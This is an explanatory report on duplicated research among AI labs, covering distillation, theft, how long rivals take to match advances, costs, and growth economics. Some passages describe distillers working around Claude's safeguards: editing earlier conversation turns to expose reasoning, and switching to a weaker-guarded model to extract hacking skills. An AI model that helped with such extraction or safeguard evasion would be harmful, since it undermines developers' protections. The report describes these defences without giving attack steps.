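How much the data helped is less clear. Epoch AI estimated that MiniMax might have gathered 100 billion tokens (pieces of words), assuming 10,000 per exchange, whereas DeepSeek had needed only about 4 billion to distil R1. Lambert, writing on Interconnects, agreed that the two larger collections could meaningfully improve a model but thought DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges would make almost no difference.

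The alleged amounts have since grown much larger. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) attributes 12.1 million exchanges to DeepSeek over 14 days in July, about 80 times the earlier total, and over 151 million to Alibaba between May and July. At the exchange length Epoch AI assumed, Alibaba's total would be about 1.5 trillion tokens, but some of the traffic had other uses. Anthropic says that, besides collecting training data, Alibaba had Claude help develop its training systems and research new architectures.

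The FBI and two other US agencies followed with an advisory on 8 September accusing Alibaba, DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot, StepFun and Z.ai of model distillation, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026). On 30 September, OpenAI accused Moonshot of wide-scale distillation, Ruberry (2026) reports in *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*.

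China's government rejects the US claims. ABC News' *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (2026) reports that a foreign ministry spokesperson urged the United States to avoid "unfounded accusations or smears", and that DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai did not immediately reply to requests for comment. The commerce ministry called distillation a neutral technique that American companies also use, according to Chen and Li's *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (2026).

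Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses and campaigns for limits on chip exports to China, so it benefits if people attribute those companies' progress to copying. Its counts are still specific enough to make some large-scale collection likely, but they are little help in estimating how much of any Chinese model's ability came from it. A more indirect clue comes from TikTok's owner, ByteDance, whose founder reportedly barred researchers from distilling rivals' models in 2023 and accepted that progress would be slower (Stan, 2026, *ByteDance banned AI distillation in 2023, before it was useful*).

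### Theft and espionage

Theft could save a rival more work than any other kind of leak. Stolen parameters would let it use the finished model without doing the final training run, and stolen code and research notes might reveal methods and dead ends that the developer never planned to disclose. Parameters lose value as newer models appear, but the notes could help the rival build several later models.

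In January 2026 a San Francisco jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. He had copied confidential documents about the chips and software in Google's AI data centres while secretly working with Chinese technology companies. In 2024 the *New York Times* reported that a hacker had entered OpenAI's internal messaging system the year before and taken details of its technology from employees' discussions, but had not reached the systems where the company builds its models.

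The known cases of theft are too few to show how much duplicate research it prevents. Victims may never discover a theft, and may prefer not to publicise one they do discover.

### Spillovers between rivals

Economists call knowledge a spillover when one organisation pays for it and others use it without paying its full cost. A competitor's research can help a company by giving it ideas, but it can also hurt the company by taking its customers. Researchers who look only at the company's profits or market value see just the combined effect.

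Nicholas Bloom, Mark Schankerman and John Van Reenen separated the effects of knowledge spillovers from those of competition in *Identifying Technology Spillovers and Product Market Rivalry* (2013), using data on several hundred US companies from 1981 to 2001. They judged how similar two companies' technology was by comparing the fields of their patents, and how directly the companies competed by comparing the industries they sold in. They could estimate each effect because many companies had similar technology but different customers, or the reverse. Companies might also increase their research together because a new opportunity had appeared, so the economists used changes in federal and state tax breaks that made research cheaper for some companies than for others.

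Research by companies with similar technology raised a company's patenting, productivity and market value, but research by direct competitors lowered its market value. Overall, these benefits were larger than the losses from competitors taking business. Research brought society an estimated return of 55%, compared with 21% for the company that paid for it.

AI labs use similar technology and sell to the same customers, so they are extreme on both measures and both effects could be strong. The study's percentages probably don't apply to AI labs, because its companies came from many industries and held patents that anyone could read, while AI labs keep their most useful methods secret instead of patenting them.

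### Can leaks make up for less compute?

Labs with less computing power have the most to gain from spillovers. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Z.ai combined. Epoch considered whether smaller labs might keep up by finding better methods first, reproducing the frontier labs' methods, or training on the outputs of frontier models. Any of these would narrow the gap only if it helped the smaller labs more than the larger ones.

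Scarcity gives smaller labs a reason to look for efficient methods, and they lose less when a risky idea fails because their training runs are smaller. But experiments also need compute, and some methods work better with more of it. Larger labs can also pay researchers more. A junior research scientist earns roughly $350,000 a year at OpenAI or Anthropic, against $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. Epoch AI therefore thinks smaller labs are unlikely to innovate more than larger ones.

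Reproducing a known method helps more, but it takes time even if the lab understands the method perfectly. A new training run might last three months, and the leaders make further progress in the meantime. Epoch AI also points out that MiniMax and Z.ai still spend much more on experiments than on final training runs, so leaks haven't removed their need to explore. But some of those experiments may be original research, in which case the spending doesn't only reflect what they failed to learn from others.

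Distillation is the only one of the three that clearly favours the smaller labs. Epoch AI's best guess is that it shrinks a tenfold compute gap severalfold without closing it. For example, if distillation let a lab reach the same ability with a third of the compute, the gap would shrink to a little over threefold. Epoch AI describes its evidence as limited and doesn't rule out a breakthrough on the scale of reasoning models that would change this conclusion.

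Larger labs gain from spillovers too. They can read DeepSeek's papers, study open-weight models in detail and hire away the people who made them. A smaller lab that publishes an efficient method may help a competitor that has ten times as many chips to run it on. China's government has also complained of copying, accusing American firms in July 2026 of training on Chinese examples, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Beijing Accuses US AI Firms of Training Models on Chinese Examples* (2026).

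### What restrictions can close

Frontier labs have mostly focused on hiding reasoning traces, the steps a model writes out before it answers. Because a trace shows how the model reached a solution, it is better training material than the answer alone. *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展* ("Anthropic reports progress against distillation"; 许, 2026) describes an experiment in which Anthropic trained student models on Claude's reasoning. A student trained on full traces scored 80.4% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software faults, compared with 71.8% for one trained on summaries. Summaries may therefore still teach a good deal, depending on how well the student could program before training.

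Anthropic now encrypts the full traces. Its *Preserved thinking* describes a further check that stops customers from altering earlier parts of a conversation to make Claude reveal its reasoning. The check applies to all API accounts (the kind developers use to build on the models) for Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, but only to newer accounts for several other models. Early evidence in Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) suggests that the company's defences have reduced the data distillers collect by 90 to 99%.

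Distillation in general may not have fallen by as much. Anthropic says Z.ai gave up trying to extract hacking skills from Claude Fable and turned to an older Claude model and another American lab's best model, whose safeguards it thought weaker. SenseTime bought recorded conversations with Claude from outside suppliers. Blocking distillers also costs money, because they are paying customers. 许 reports that Anthropic turned away requests amounting to trillions of tokens.

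A lab can go further and limit who can use a model. As of September, Anthropic had seen no attempts to distil Mythos Preview or Mythos 5, neither of which was open to the general public. But limiting access loses sales, and if the lab announces what the model can do, rivals still learn that it is possible. Where distillation was saving rivals work, blocking it also makes them do more of the research themselves, which increases duplication.

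Restrictions on staff mainly delay the spread of knowledge. California, where most of the American frontier labs are based, doesn't enforce most agreements that bar employees from joining a competitor. Britain is more willing to enforce them, and *Business Insider* reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind was holding some of its staff there to such agreements for up to a year, on full pay. Those employees would still remember what they had learned, but after a year their new employer might already have discovered much of it independently.

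## How long and how much money it takes to reproduce a rival's method

Rivals have usually matched a major AI advance within a year of its first public demonstration, and in recent cases within four to seven months. Some copied the method, while others reached the same capability in their own way. The table below includes both. It measures the time from the first announcement to the rival's announcement, except for Gopher, where it uses the date DeepMind finished the model.

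The GPT-3 entries come from *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, a set of case studies by Rethink Priorities. The AlphaFold 2 scores come from Epoch AI. SemiAnalysis, a research firm, compared GPT-4o with DeepSeek V3. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, compared GPT-5.2 with GLM-5.2. For the Kimi K2.6 entry, Epoch AI scored both models on its Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results into one number. The two AlphaFold systems predict protein shapes, and the rest are language models.

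| Advance | Matched by | Lag | How closely |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (OpenAI), May 2020 | Gopher (DeepMind), December 2020 | 7 months | Better model of similar design |
| GPT-3 (OpenAI), May 2020 | OPT-175B (Meta), May 2022 | 23 months | Deliberate copy, about equally good |
| AlphaFold 2 (DeepMind), November 2020 | RoseTTAFold (University of Washington), July 2021 | 7 months | 80.3% on a test of accuracy, against 90.2% |
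| GPT-4 (OpenAI), March 2023 | Gemini Ultra (Google), December 2023; Claude 3 Opus (Anthropic), March 2024 | 9 and 12 months | Ahead on most of their makers' own tests |
| AlphaFold 3 (Google DeepMind), May 2024 | Chai-1 (Chai Discovery), September 2024; Boltz-1 (MIT), November 2024 | 4 and 6 months | About equal on their makers' own tests |
| GPT-4o (OpenAI), May 2024 | DeepSeek V3, December 2024 | 7 months | 94.1 on a combined score, against 95.5 |
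| o1-preview (OpenAI), September 2024 | DeepSeek-R1, January 2025 | 4 months | Between o1-mini and the full o1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro (Google), November 2025 | Kimi K2.6 (Moonshot), April 2026 | 5 months | 151.6 on Epoch AI's index, against 153.5 |
| GPT-5.2 (OpenAI), December 2025 | GLM-5.2 (Z.ai), June 2026 | 6 months | Similar overall |

### What the followers had to go on

DeepMind took seven months to match GPT-3 and Meta took 23, although both could read the same paper. Meta's final training run took about two months, according to its own paper, so most of the 23 months passed before that run began. According to Rethink Priorities, DeepMind already had the engineers, data and computing power it needed, but had not realised how useful models like GPT-3 would be or how predictably they would improve with size. For most other organisations, the main obstacle was the cost of computing power,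 followed by the difficulty of finding people who could train such large models. EleutherAI, an independent research collective, set out to copy GPT-3 but had not succeeded by late 2022.

The academics who built RoseTTAFold worked from DeepMind's outline of AlphaFold 2's design. DeepMind had not yet disclosed the exact architecture, the training techniques or how it measured errors during training. It published those details on 15 July 2021, the same day RoseTTAFold's paper came out. RoseTTAFold was clearly less accurate than AlphaFold 2, though it probably used about half as much training compute.

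DeepMind described AlphaFold 3's method in detail in May 2024 but withheld the code until November. By then, two other groups had built systems about as accurate. The fuller description probably helped them, but they also had the AlphaFold 2 code to build on, and more teams were working on the problem.

How long DeepSeek took to match o1 depends on which model counts as o1. OpenAI released a preview and a smaller model, o1-mini, in September 2024, and the full model in December. On Epoch AI's index, o1-mini scores about 137 and the full o1 about 143, while DeepSeek-R1 scored about 139 in another edition of the index. By these scores, DeepSeek passed o1-mini in four months but had not yet reached the full o1, which was then about a month old. Epoch AI estimates that R1 took about a tenth as much training compute as o1, although its figure for o1 is speculative.

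### How far behind followers are now

From 2023 to December 2025, Chinese models trailed American ones by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14 months, according to Epoch AI. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an average lag for open-weight models of about three months in October 2025 and four months in May 2026. Many of the best open-weight models are Chinese, so the two sets of estimates largely describe the same companies.

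Lags on particular skills tend to be longer. In October 2026 Epoch AI put the best open-weight model six to seven months behind in hacking and other cyber skills. A month earlier it found a lag of about seven months on a test of whether models can follow furniture assembly from photographs. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* reports that Britain's AI Security Institute estimates a slightly shorter lag in cyber skills, of four to seven months, down from six to ten. CAISI put DeepSeek V4 Pro eight months behind, according to FutureSearch.

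Estimates of how far Z.ai's GLM-5.2, released in mid-June 2026, lagged behind rival models ranged from two to six months, depending on the test. CAISI found it about as good overall as a six-month-old model, but as good at cyber tasks as Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months old. AISI, the British institute, reached the same conclusion on narrow cyber tasks. The blogger yaroslavvb, using a different combined index in *How far behind is open-source AI?* (2026), found it level with a model from 3.4 months earlier. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) described it as a rival to GPT-5.5, which was then eight weeks old.

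How well a company's model appears to perform also depends on which rival the company compares it with. In benchmark results that Moonshot published in July 2026, its Kimi K3 model beat Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of 35 tests but beat Claude Fable 5 on only 12 (scaling01, *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, 2026).

These averages probably make followers look closer than they are. *How far behind are open models?* explains a common way to calculate them. For each benchmark, the analysts choose scores 5% apart and count the months between the first closed model to reach each score and the first open one. The average excludes scores that no open model has reached, and so leaves out the tasks on which open models may be furthest behind.

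The gap in ability can also be larger than the lag suggests. Epoch AI's average lag of four months corresponds to a gap of eight points on its index, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart. An open model that matches a four-month-old closed model may therefore need much longer than four months to match the best current closed model.

### What a lag leaves out

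A model's release date doesn't show when the lab first had it working. OpenAI had probably finished training GPT-3 seven months before it published the paper, and DeepMind finished Gopher in December 2020 but announced it a year later. That puts DeepMind 14 months behind OpenAI in finishing its model and about 18 months behind in announcing it. Rethink Priorities thinks OpenAI held back its paper by about four months and DeepMind by about nine, partly to delay wide access to a powerful model.

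OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022, seven months before its release. Rivals that appeared nine to twelve months behind based on release dates may have been further behind in development, depending on how long they tested their own models. Release dates can also overstate the lag. Epoch AI reports a rumour that Anthropic reproduced o1's reasoning technique within about two weeks of the model's announcement, but Anthropic's first public reasoning model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, came out five months after it.

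A short lag may also mean that the rival had a head start. DeepMind had already begun building larger models when GPT-3 appeared, so some of its work before December 2020 would have happened without GPT-3. Measuring how quickly a lab can reproduce a method requires knowing when the lab started and how much it already knew.

A lab can also match a rival's benchmark score without reproducing its method. Rethink Priorities counts a model as a replication only if it has the same architecture, is trained from scratch and scores within 2% of the original. OPT-175B met that standard, whereas Gopher was a better model that followed a similar approach. Distillation can raise a lab's scores without giving it the original method. Researchers at the security company Graphistry suggested that Z.ai might have made GLM-5.2 by distillation, but Z.ai did not respond to Axios's request for comment.

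Falling computing costs shorten the lag between a leader and its rivals even if nothing leaks. Suppose a training run costs $100 million today and its price halves every year. A company that already knows the method but can afford only $25 million will match the result in two years. If the price fell by three quarters each year instead, the lag would be one year. An outsider who saw only the release dates might attribute the delay to secrecy, even though it came entirely from the company's budget.

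The table also includes only advances that outsiders could see and that a rival eventually matched. If a lab has a private data-cleaning technique that makes training 10% cheaper, outsiders can't record when rivals find it too. The four-to-seven-month lags are therefore better evidence of how long a capability is available only to one company's customers than of how long rivals take to find a secret method.

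### What it cost to make GPT-3 and to match it

GPT-3 is the only case here with detailed public estimates of the cost of both the original and the reproduction. Rethink Priorities gives these figures for compute and staff, with 90% intervals in brackets.

| | GPT-3 | OPT-175B |
|---|---|---|
| Final training run | $12 million ($5–33 million) | $1.7 million ($1.5–2.3 million) |
| All compute, including trials and failures | $49 million ($15–130 million) | $6 million ($4–10 million) |
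| Core team | 25 people | 11 people |

Meta apparently spent about an eighth as much on compute as OpenAI, but much of the saving came from better hardware. Its Nvidia A100 chips could be up to six times as efficient as the V100s that OpenAI used. Meta's $6 million of computing would have cost $36 million on the older chips if the A100s were six times as efficient, or $18 million if they were three times as efficient. Those figures are almost three-quarters and just over a third of OpenAI's bill. On those assumptions, OpenAI's paper and the public software that followed saved Meta between a quarter and two-thirds of the cost. The estimate of GPT-3's cost is so uncertain that the actual saving could be much larger or smaller.

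Meta seems to have run most of the trials too. Its total cost was about three and a half times that of its final run, compared with about four times for OpenAI. Even with a published recipe, a team has to get thousands of chips working together and find out why a run has gone wrong. A lab reproducing a secret method has to do all of that and also work out the method.

Skill can replace some of this spending, so the cheapest reproductions are available mainly to other leading labs. Rethink Priorities estimated that an organisation with only about $2 million for compute could copy GPT-3 if it had staff and hardware that only the top three to seven labs had in 2022. With $10 million, it could afford more failed runs and wasted chip time, and would need only about four people with a combined two years' experience training large models.

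### Experiments a follower still pays for

A follower that learned everything useful from the leaders could, in principle, use nearly all its research compute for final training runs, so those runs should make up a larger share of its spending than they do at a leading lab. Denain and Wu tested this prediction with the three companies whose spending they could estimate.

MiniMax fits this pattern, since the share of its spending that went to final runs was more than twice OpenAI's. Z.ai (also known as Zhipu) barely fits, because its share was only slightly above OpenAI's. Excluding final runs, MiniMax spent about $109 million, roughly three times what it spent on the runs themselves, and Z.ai spent about $189 million, roughly seven times. Denain and Wu call the evidence inconclusive because it covers only three companies and has wide margins of error. Without the models whose cost they had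 to guess, MiniMax would barely fit either.

The shares measure spending rather than computation. Chips usually sit idle more often during experiments than during final training, while engineers fix bugs or wait for other jobs, so a dollar spent on experiments buys less computation. None of the three companies has disclosed how much of its experimentation went into finding out what another lab already knew.

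### Imitation in older industries

In *Imitation Costs and Patents*, Mansfield, Schwartz and Wagner (1981) asked companies what it cost to copy 48 new products from American chemical, drug, electronics and machinery firms. Competitors had copied 34 of them. For the other 14, the innovating companies estimated what an imitator would have to spend. The costs covered everything from an imitator's first applied research to the product's launch, including building a factory and starting marketing.

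On average, imitating a product cost 65% as much as developing the original and took 70% as long, according to Mansfield's summary in *Microeconomics of Technological Innovation*. For about half the products, however, imitation cost either less than 40% or more than 90% as much as the original. For about one in seven, it cost at least as much, often because the innovator had specialised know-how that imitators could not easily get.

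Patents gave limited protection against copying. Rivals copied 60% of the successful patented products within four years. Companies estimated that a patent raised the cost of copying by a median of 11%, or about 30% for prescription drugs. For two products without patents, they thought a patent would have made copying cheaper, because the application would have disclosed information they were keeping secret.

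These ratios can't simply be applied to AI. Imitators in the study could buy the finished product and take it apart, and much of their spending went on factories and marketing, which they would have needed even with leaked information. At OpenAI in 2024, nine-tenths of research and development compute went to work other than the final training runs of released models, so a rival with perfect information might have saved much more than 35%. Nobody can calculate the time ratio for recent AI models, because labs rarely disclose when they began work on a method.

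### Why a follower needs research of its own

A company can learn from rivals' research only if it understands the subject well enough to use what it hears. The economists Wesley Cohen and Daniel Levinthal argued in *Innovation and Learning* (1989) that doing research produces discoveries and also builds a company's ability to recognise and use other people's. They later called this ability absorptive capacity.

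They wrote the growth of a company's useful knowledge as

z = M + γ(θS + T)

M is the company's own research, S is all its rivals' research, and θ is the share of S that leaks out. T is knowledge from outside the industry, such as university research. The important term is γ, the fraction of the leaked research and T that the company can absorb. It lies between 0 and 1 and increases with the company's own research, although each extra unit of research adds less. The harder the knowledge is to learn, the more research the company must do itself to absorb it.

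Suppose a lab's rivals do 100 units of research, half of it leaks, and nothing comes from outside the industry. If the lab does 10 units of its own research, it might absorb a fifth of what leaks, giving it 20 units of knowledge in all. If it does 20 units and can then absorb 35%, it ends up with 37.5. The extra 10 units of research add 17.5 units of knowledge, compared with 10 if nothing had leaked.

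More leakage can make companies do more research, because each has more to gain from understanding its rivals' work. But it also discourages research by letting rivals benefit from what a company discovers. Cohen and Levinthal's model doesn't settle which effect is larger, but it explains why companies that could wait for others' results still pay for laboratories.

Waste is hard to identify when a lab reproduces a rival's work. If a follower spends $1 million repeating an experiment whose outcome has already leaked, it learns nothing new about the outcome, but its staff may learn how to run later experiments. Counting the whole $1 million as duplicated research would overstate the waste. Publishing the result would save the follower part of the money, but it might well spend the rest anyway.

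### What an estimate of the total would need

No public source measures how much the AI industry spends on duplicated research. In principle, the total is the sum of R(1 − f)s over all the labs, where R is a lab's research and development compute, f is the share of R that went on final training runs, and s is the share of the remainder that went on questions another lab had already answered. Outsiders have rough figures for R at a few companies, even rougher ones for f, and none for s.

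Budgets alone give a crude upper limit on spending on repeated work. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI projected about $9 billion of research and development compute in 2025 and, based on press accounts, that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on training its models that year. If final training runs took a tenth of each, as they did at OpenAI in 2024, the two companies spent $8.1 billion and $3.7 billion on everything else. A result is repeated only if both companies paid for it. If each result costs both the same, and ignoring results from earlier years, the repeated work can't exceed the smaller budget of $3.7 billion, a little under a third of the combined $11.8 billion.

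With more labs, the upper limit on duplicated spending under the same assumptions is their combined budget minus the largest single budget. Actual duplication could be far lower. If only a fifth of Anthropic's experiments had overlapped with OpenAI's, the duplicated compute would have cost about $0.7 billion. The estimate excludes Google, Meta and xAI because they don't publish comparable figures, and including them could raise the limit by billions of dollars.

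A proper estimate would need internal records from several labs showing which question each experiment was meant to answer, when the lab got the answer, and how much compute and staff time it took. An auditor could then use the dates to find experiments that began after another lab already had a reliable answer. The auditor would have to exclude repeats that were worth running to check a doubtful result or train staff.

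Spending on this scale is probably growing quickly. Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on computing and infrastructure between July and September 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. That figure includes the cost of serving customers, so it can't be used directly in the formula.

### AI systems that choose the experiments

AI systems can now do some of the searching, which could make reproduction much cheaper. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested how efficiently models choose experiments. It used eight research problems with no published solutions, on subjects such as selecting training data and making models resist hostile prompts. Each model planned its experiments in words, and a separate coding agent, the same one throughout, ran them on a single chip and reported the results. Each attempt could use up to 40 hours of chip time. The researchers recruited 24 human experts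 to work under the same limits and compared the models with the best expert attempt on each problem.

Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient with chip time as the best experts (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37). An attempt cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for an expert. Efficiency at the frontier had doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that. The quality of the models' final results doubled about every 14.6 months. A lab that wants to match a known result may care more about reaching it sooner than about improving on it.

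Most of that difference in price would not carry over to a frontier lab. Chip time accounts for at most $100 of either figure, so the saving comes mainly from wages. But Rethink Priorities estimated that in a typical project to build a model like GPT-3, compute cost 16 times as much as salaries. Cutting the salary bill to a thirtieth would therefore save only about 6% of the total. If three-quarters of the compute went on trials, as the estimates for GPT-3 suggest, making those trials 2.3 times as efficient would save about 40%.

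That larger saving assumes the test reflects real research. Its problems fit on one chip and give quick, clear scores, whereas researchers at frontier labs often have to invent their own measure of progress. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring rule on four of the problems, an earlier model, Claude Opus 5.0, fell from 1.12 times the experts' efficiency to 0.54 times, though with so few problems the drop was not statistically significant. Models were also worse than the best experts at telling a real improvement from chance. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a different random starting point, so a lab that relied on it might waste compute following up lucky results.

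The models recombined known ideas rather than inventing new ones. Jaffe and Sherburn classified 540 of the solutions the models chose to submit and found none with a structural component new to the literature. The experts submitted none either. Recombining known ideas may be enough to match a rival whose secret is a good mixture of published techniques, but it would help less if the rival had invented a new technique.

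Models are also getting better at predicting the results of experiments. Jaffe and Sherburn gave them descriptions of 1,173 experiments, along with earlier results from the same attempts, and asked them to predict the scores. The best models have closed about half the gap between the accuracy of guessing the previous score and the highest accuracy that random variation allows. A model that could reliably predict failures would let a lab skip many dead ends, including ones its rivals have found and kept secret.

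Leading labs can use the same systems, often with more chips and sometimes with better, unreleased models. Epoch AI thinks this could widen the gap between companies with a lot of compute and those with little, even if the difference in compute stays the same. AI systems that do research could therefore make each method cheaper to reproduce without helping followers catch up, because the leaders would also find new methods faster.

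## Does duplicated research slow capability progress?

Repeating a rival's work wastes money, but it slows AI progress only if the lab would otherwise have used the chips and researchers to find something new. Growth economists have a standard way to model this loss, and they have studied several episodes in which inventions became public sooner or later than usual, though none involved AI labs. The evidence suggests that secrecy slows followers much more than leaders. Openness could even slow the leader if it caused labs to cut their research budgets modestly.

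### Why doubling research doesn't double discoveries

Jones (1995), in *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth*, revised earlier models in which more research meant ever faster growth, because data from industrialised countries didn't fit that prediction. In the revised model, the number of new ideas found each year is

Ȧ = δ × L^λ × A^φ

L is research effort, which economists measure in researchers or spending, and A is the stock of ideas already discovered. The constant δ sets how productive research is. The exponent φ is positive if past ideas make new ones easier to find and negative if they make them harder to find.

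The exponent λ (lambda) measures how much more the world discovers when more people do research at once. If λ is 1, doubling research doubles the number of new ideas. If λ is 0.5, doubling research produces only 41% more new ideas, and it takes four times the research to produce twice as many.

Jones and Williams (1999), in *Too Much of a Good Thing?*, call this shortfall the "stepping on toes" effect and attribute it to duplication. Two researchers may improve inkjet printers in the same way without knowing about each other, or two companies may knowingly race for the same patent. But λ could be below 1 even if labs shared everything, because large teams spend time coordinating and some experiments can't begin until others end.

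### What the exponent might be

Jones and Williams put λ at about 0.5 or higher for the American economy. They multiplied a cautious estimate of the yearly return on research (30%) by research's share of output (2.2%), then divided by yearly productivity growth (1.25%). They doubt the economist Sam Kortum's estimate of about 0.2, partly because it relies on patent counts. *Estimating Idea Production* (2024), a survey of methods, cites a meta-analysis by Sequeira and Neves that found fairly strong diminishing returns to research effort.

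Growth data alone can't show how much duplication slows progress, because a high λ fits the data about as well as a low one if ideas also become harder to find more quickly. For example, the economist Nicholas Bloom and his colleagues estimated an exponent of 3.1 for how fast research productivity falls as technology advances. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) notes that they assumed a λ of 1, meaning no duplication. If λ were 0.5, the same growth rates would imply an exponent of about 1.55.

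The figures for AI are mostly assumptions. *GATE* (2025), a model of how AI automation might affect the economy, uses 0.4 for software research in one calculation and 0.14 in another. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) uses 0.5 for the compute a lab spends on research. Nobody has measured how much of the shortfall comes from labs repeating each other's work.

### Three equal labs

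Suppose three labs each do one unit of research a year, and each can also use a share s of what the other two do. A lab's effective research is then 1 + 2s, and if λ is 0.5, its pace of discovery is √(1 + 2s). The pace is 1 if nothing leaks, 1.41 if half leaks and 1.73 if the labs share everything. Full sharing would raise the pace by 73% if nothing had leaked before, and by about 22% if half had. These figures assume that each lab does as much research as before, even though its rivals get the results.

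| Exponent λ | Gain from full sharing if nothing leaked before | Gain if half leaked before |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 25% | 8% |
| 0.4 | 55% | 18% |
| 0.5 | 73% | 22% |
| 1 | 200% | 50% |

In this example, λ covers only the overlap and delay that would remain if labs shared everything, while s captures the effect of secrecy. Sharing can therefore help less when λ is low, even though a low λ is supposed to mean more duplication. Real estimates of λ probably mix the two effects. If so, sharing would raise λ as well as s, and the table understates the gain. But the example also assumes that labs divide up the work once they can see each other's results. If they kept running the same experiments anyway, they would gain less.

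Over time, the loss from secrecy approaches a fixed delay. Going from half leakage to full sharing is like having 50% more research, which growing labs would reach later anyway. If their research effort doubles every year, it grows by half in about seven months, so secretive labs would eventually be about seven months behind where they would have been with full sharing. If nothing leaked, the delay would approach 19 months. These delays don't depend on λ, because it reduces the benefits of sharing and growth equally.

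Gan's model applies the same idea to a shorter period, from AI that automates machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. This takes 18 months in the main scenario. Halving the share of compute that goes to research, from 50% to 25%, lengthens it to only 22.1 months, because total compute keeps doubling every six months. By the same formula, a 50% increase in effective research would shorten the 18 months to 15.8, and a threefold increase would shorten it to 12.5. The scenario is illustrative, but when compute is growing quickly, large changes in research efficiency generally move the finishing date by only a few months.

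### Inventions that became public sooner

American patent applications used to stay secret until the patent office granted them, which took about three and a half years on average in 2000. The American Inventors Protection Act changed this for applications filed from 29 November 2000, requiring the office to publish them 18 months after filing, as most other countries already did. Applicants who didn't seek protection abroad could opt out.

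*Patent Publication and Innovation* (Hegde, Herkenhoff and Zhu, 2023) compared American patents with their European "twins", which cover the same inventions but weren't affected by the law. After the law took effect, later patents cited the American ones more often and sooner. Very similar patents began to overlap less, and applicants abandoned fewer applications, which suggests they were wasting less effort on ideas that others had already claimed. An earlier version of the study (Hegde, Herkenhoff and Zhu, 2022), covering 316,563 American applications with European twins, reports a 14.7% rise in citations over ten years and a 25 to 29% shorter wait for the first few citations.

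Lück, Balsmeier and two colleagues (2020) looked for duplication more directly in *Early Disclosure of Invention and Reduced Duplication*. Patent examiners reject a claim if an earlier patent already covers the idea or makes it obvious, so these rejections show where a later inventor arrived at something already taken. The study compared American patents filed in the month before the law took effect with those filed in the month after, using 17,382 patents whose owners had not also filed abroad. The patents filed after the law took effect led to about 10 to 13% fewer rejections of later claims by American examiners. Two other comparisons, one using European counterparts of American patents and the other using American patents whose owners had also filed abroad, gave smaller reductions of about 3 to 7%. Patents whose applicants had opted out of early publication showed no significant change,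 as expected if publication caused the drop.

A drop in rejected claims doesn't prove an equal drop in repeated research. A company may do the work, discover that a rival has claimed the idea and decide not to apply. Lück and colleagues allow that companies may have saved only the time of lawyers, inventors and examiners. They saw no fall in research spending or patenting. Hegde and colleagues found that research spending rose by 4% among companies with one standard deviation more exposure to the change, a difference equivalent to publishing about 16 months earlier. Companies seem to have put at least some of what they saved into more research.

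Disclosure probably reduces duplication in AI too, but the size of the effect may differ. Rivals now match many AI advances in four to seven months, so publishing methods after 18 months would prevent little repeated work. Immediate publication could prevent much more. Hegde and colleagues also found larger effects in fields where more applicants opted out, which suggests disclosure matters most where companies value secrecy, as AI labs do.

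The rise in research spending is weaker evidence about AI, because a lab that had to publish its training recipes without patent protection might cut its research.

### Inventions that the government kept secret

During the Second World War, the US patent office ordered more than 11,000 patent applications into secrecy, covering subjects from radar to synthetic rubber. It lifted nearly all the remaining orders on 30 November 1945, so early wartime inventions generally stayed secret longer than later ones. *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation* (Gross, 2022) used this difference to estimate the effect of long secrecy on later work, comparing secret patents with others in the same field and year.

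Later patents from companies without wartime research contracts were nearly 15% more likely to cite a secret invention from 1945 than one from 1940. Gross estimates that the 1945 inventions received about 1.65 times as many citations overall. The gap was mostly in patents filed three or four years after the original and then faded. Gross interprets this as a missing generation of follow-on work rather than a permanent loss of ideas.

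Inventors with government research contracts suffered no detectable loss of citations. They could ask permission to show secret inventions to others, especially military suppliers, so limited sharing may have preserved some of the follow-on work. But they also had a government customer, which makes it hard to tell how much the sharing helped.

Companies with a high proportion of secret inventions also tended to stop patenting in the affected fields, and the effects lasted until at least 1960. Small companies reacted more than large ones. But besides hiding information, the orders also delayed patents and could keep products off the market. Du Pont's 1944 and 1946 catalogues listed almost none of the chemical terms that had first appeared in the titles of secret patents. An AI lab can sell a model without revealing how it built it, so it has no similar reason to leave the field. The delay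 in follow-on work is more relevant to AI, although leaks and independent rediscovery would probably shorten it.

### Genes that companies had to pay to use

Restricting how people can use knowledge can slow later work even when the knowledge is public. In 1999 the private company Celera began sequencing the human genome in competition with the public Human Genome Project, which posted its data online within 24 hours. Celera released its draft in 2001. Anyone could view it, and academics could use it for non-commercial research, but companies had to pay for the data and negotiate licences for any products. The restrictions on each gene ended once the public project had also sequenced it, and by 2003 the project had sequenced them all.

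Williams (2012), in *Intellectual property rights and innovation*, studied 1,682 genes that Celera had held this way. By 2009, researchers had published an average of 1.2 papers on each, compared with 2.1 for other genes sequenced in the same year. About 3% of Celera's genes were used in a diagnostic test, compared with 5.4% of the others. Celera's genes might simply have been less promising, so Williams also examined what happened when the restrictions on a gene ended and whether longer restrictions did more harm. Williams estimated that the restrictions reduced later research and product development by 20 to 30%.

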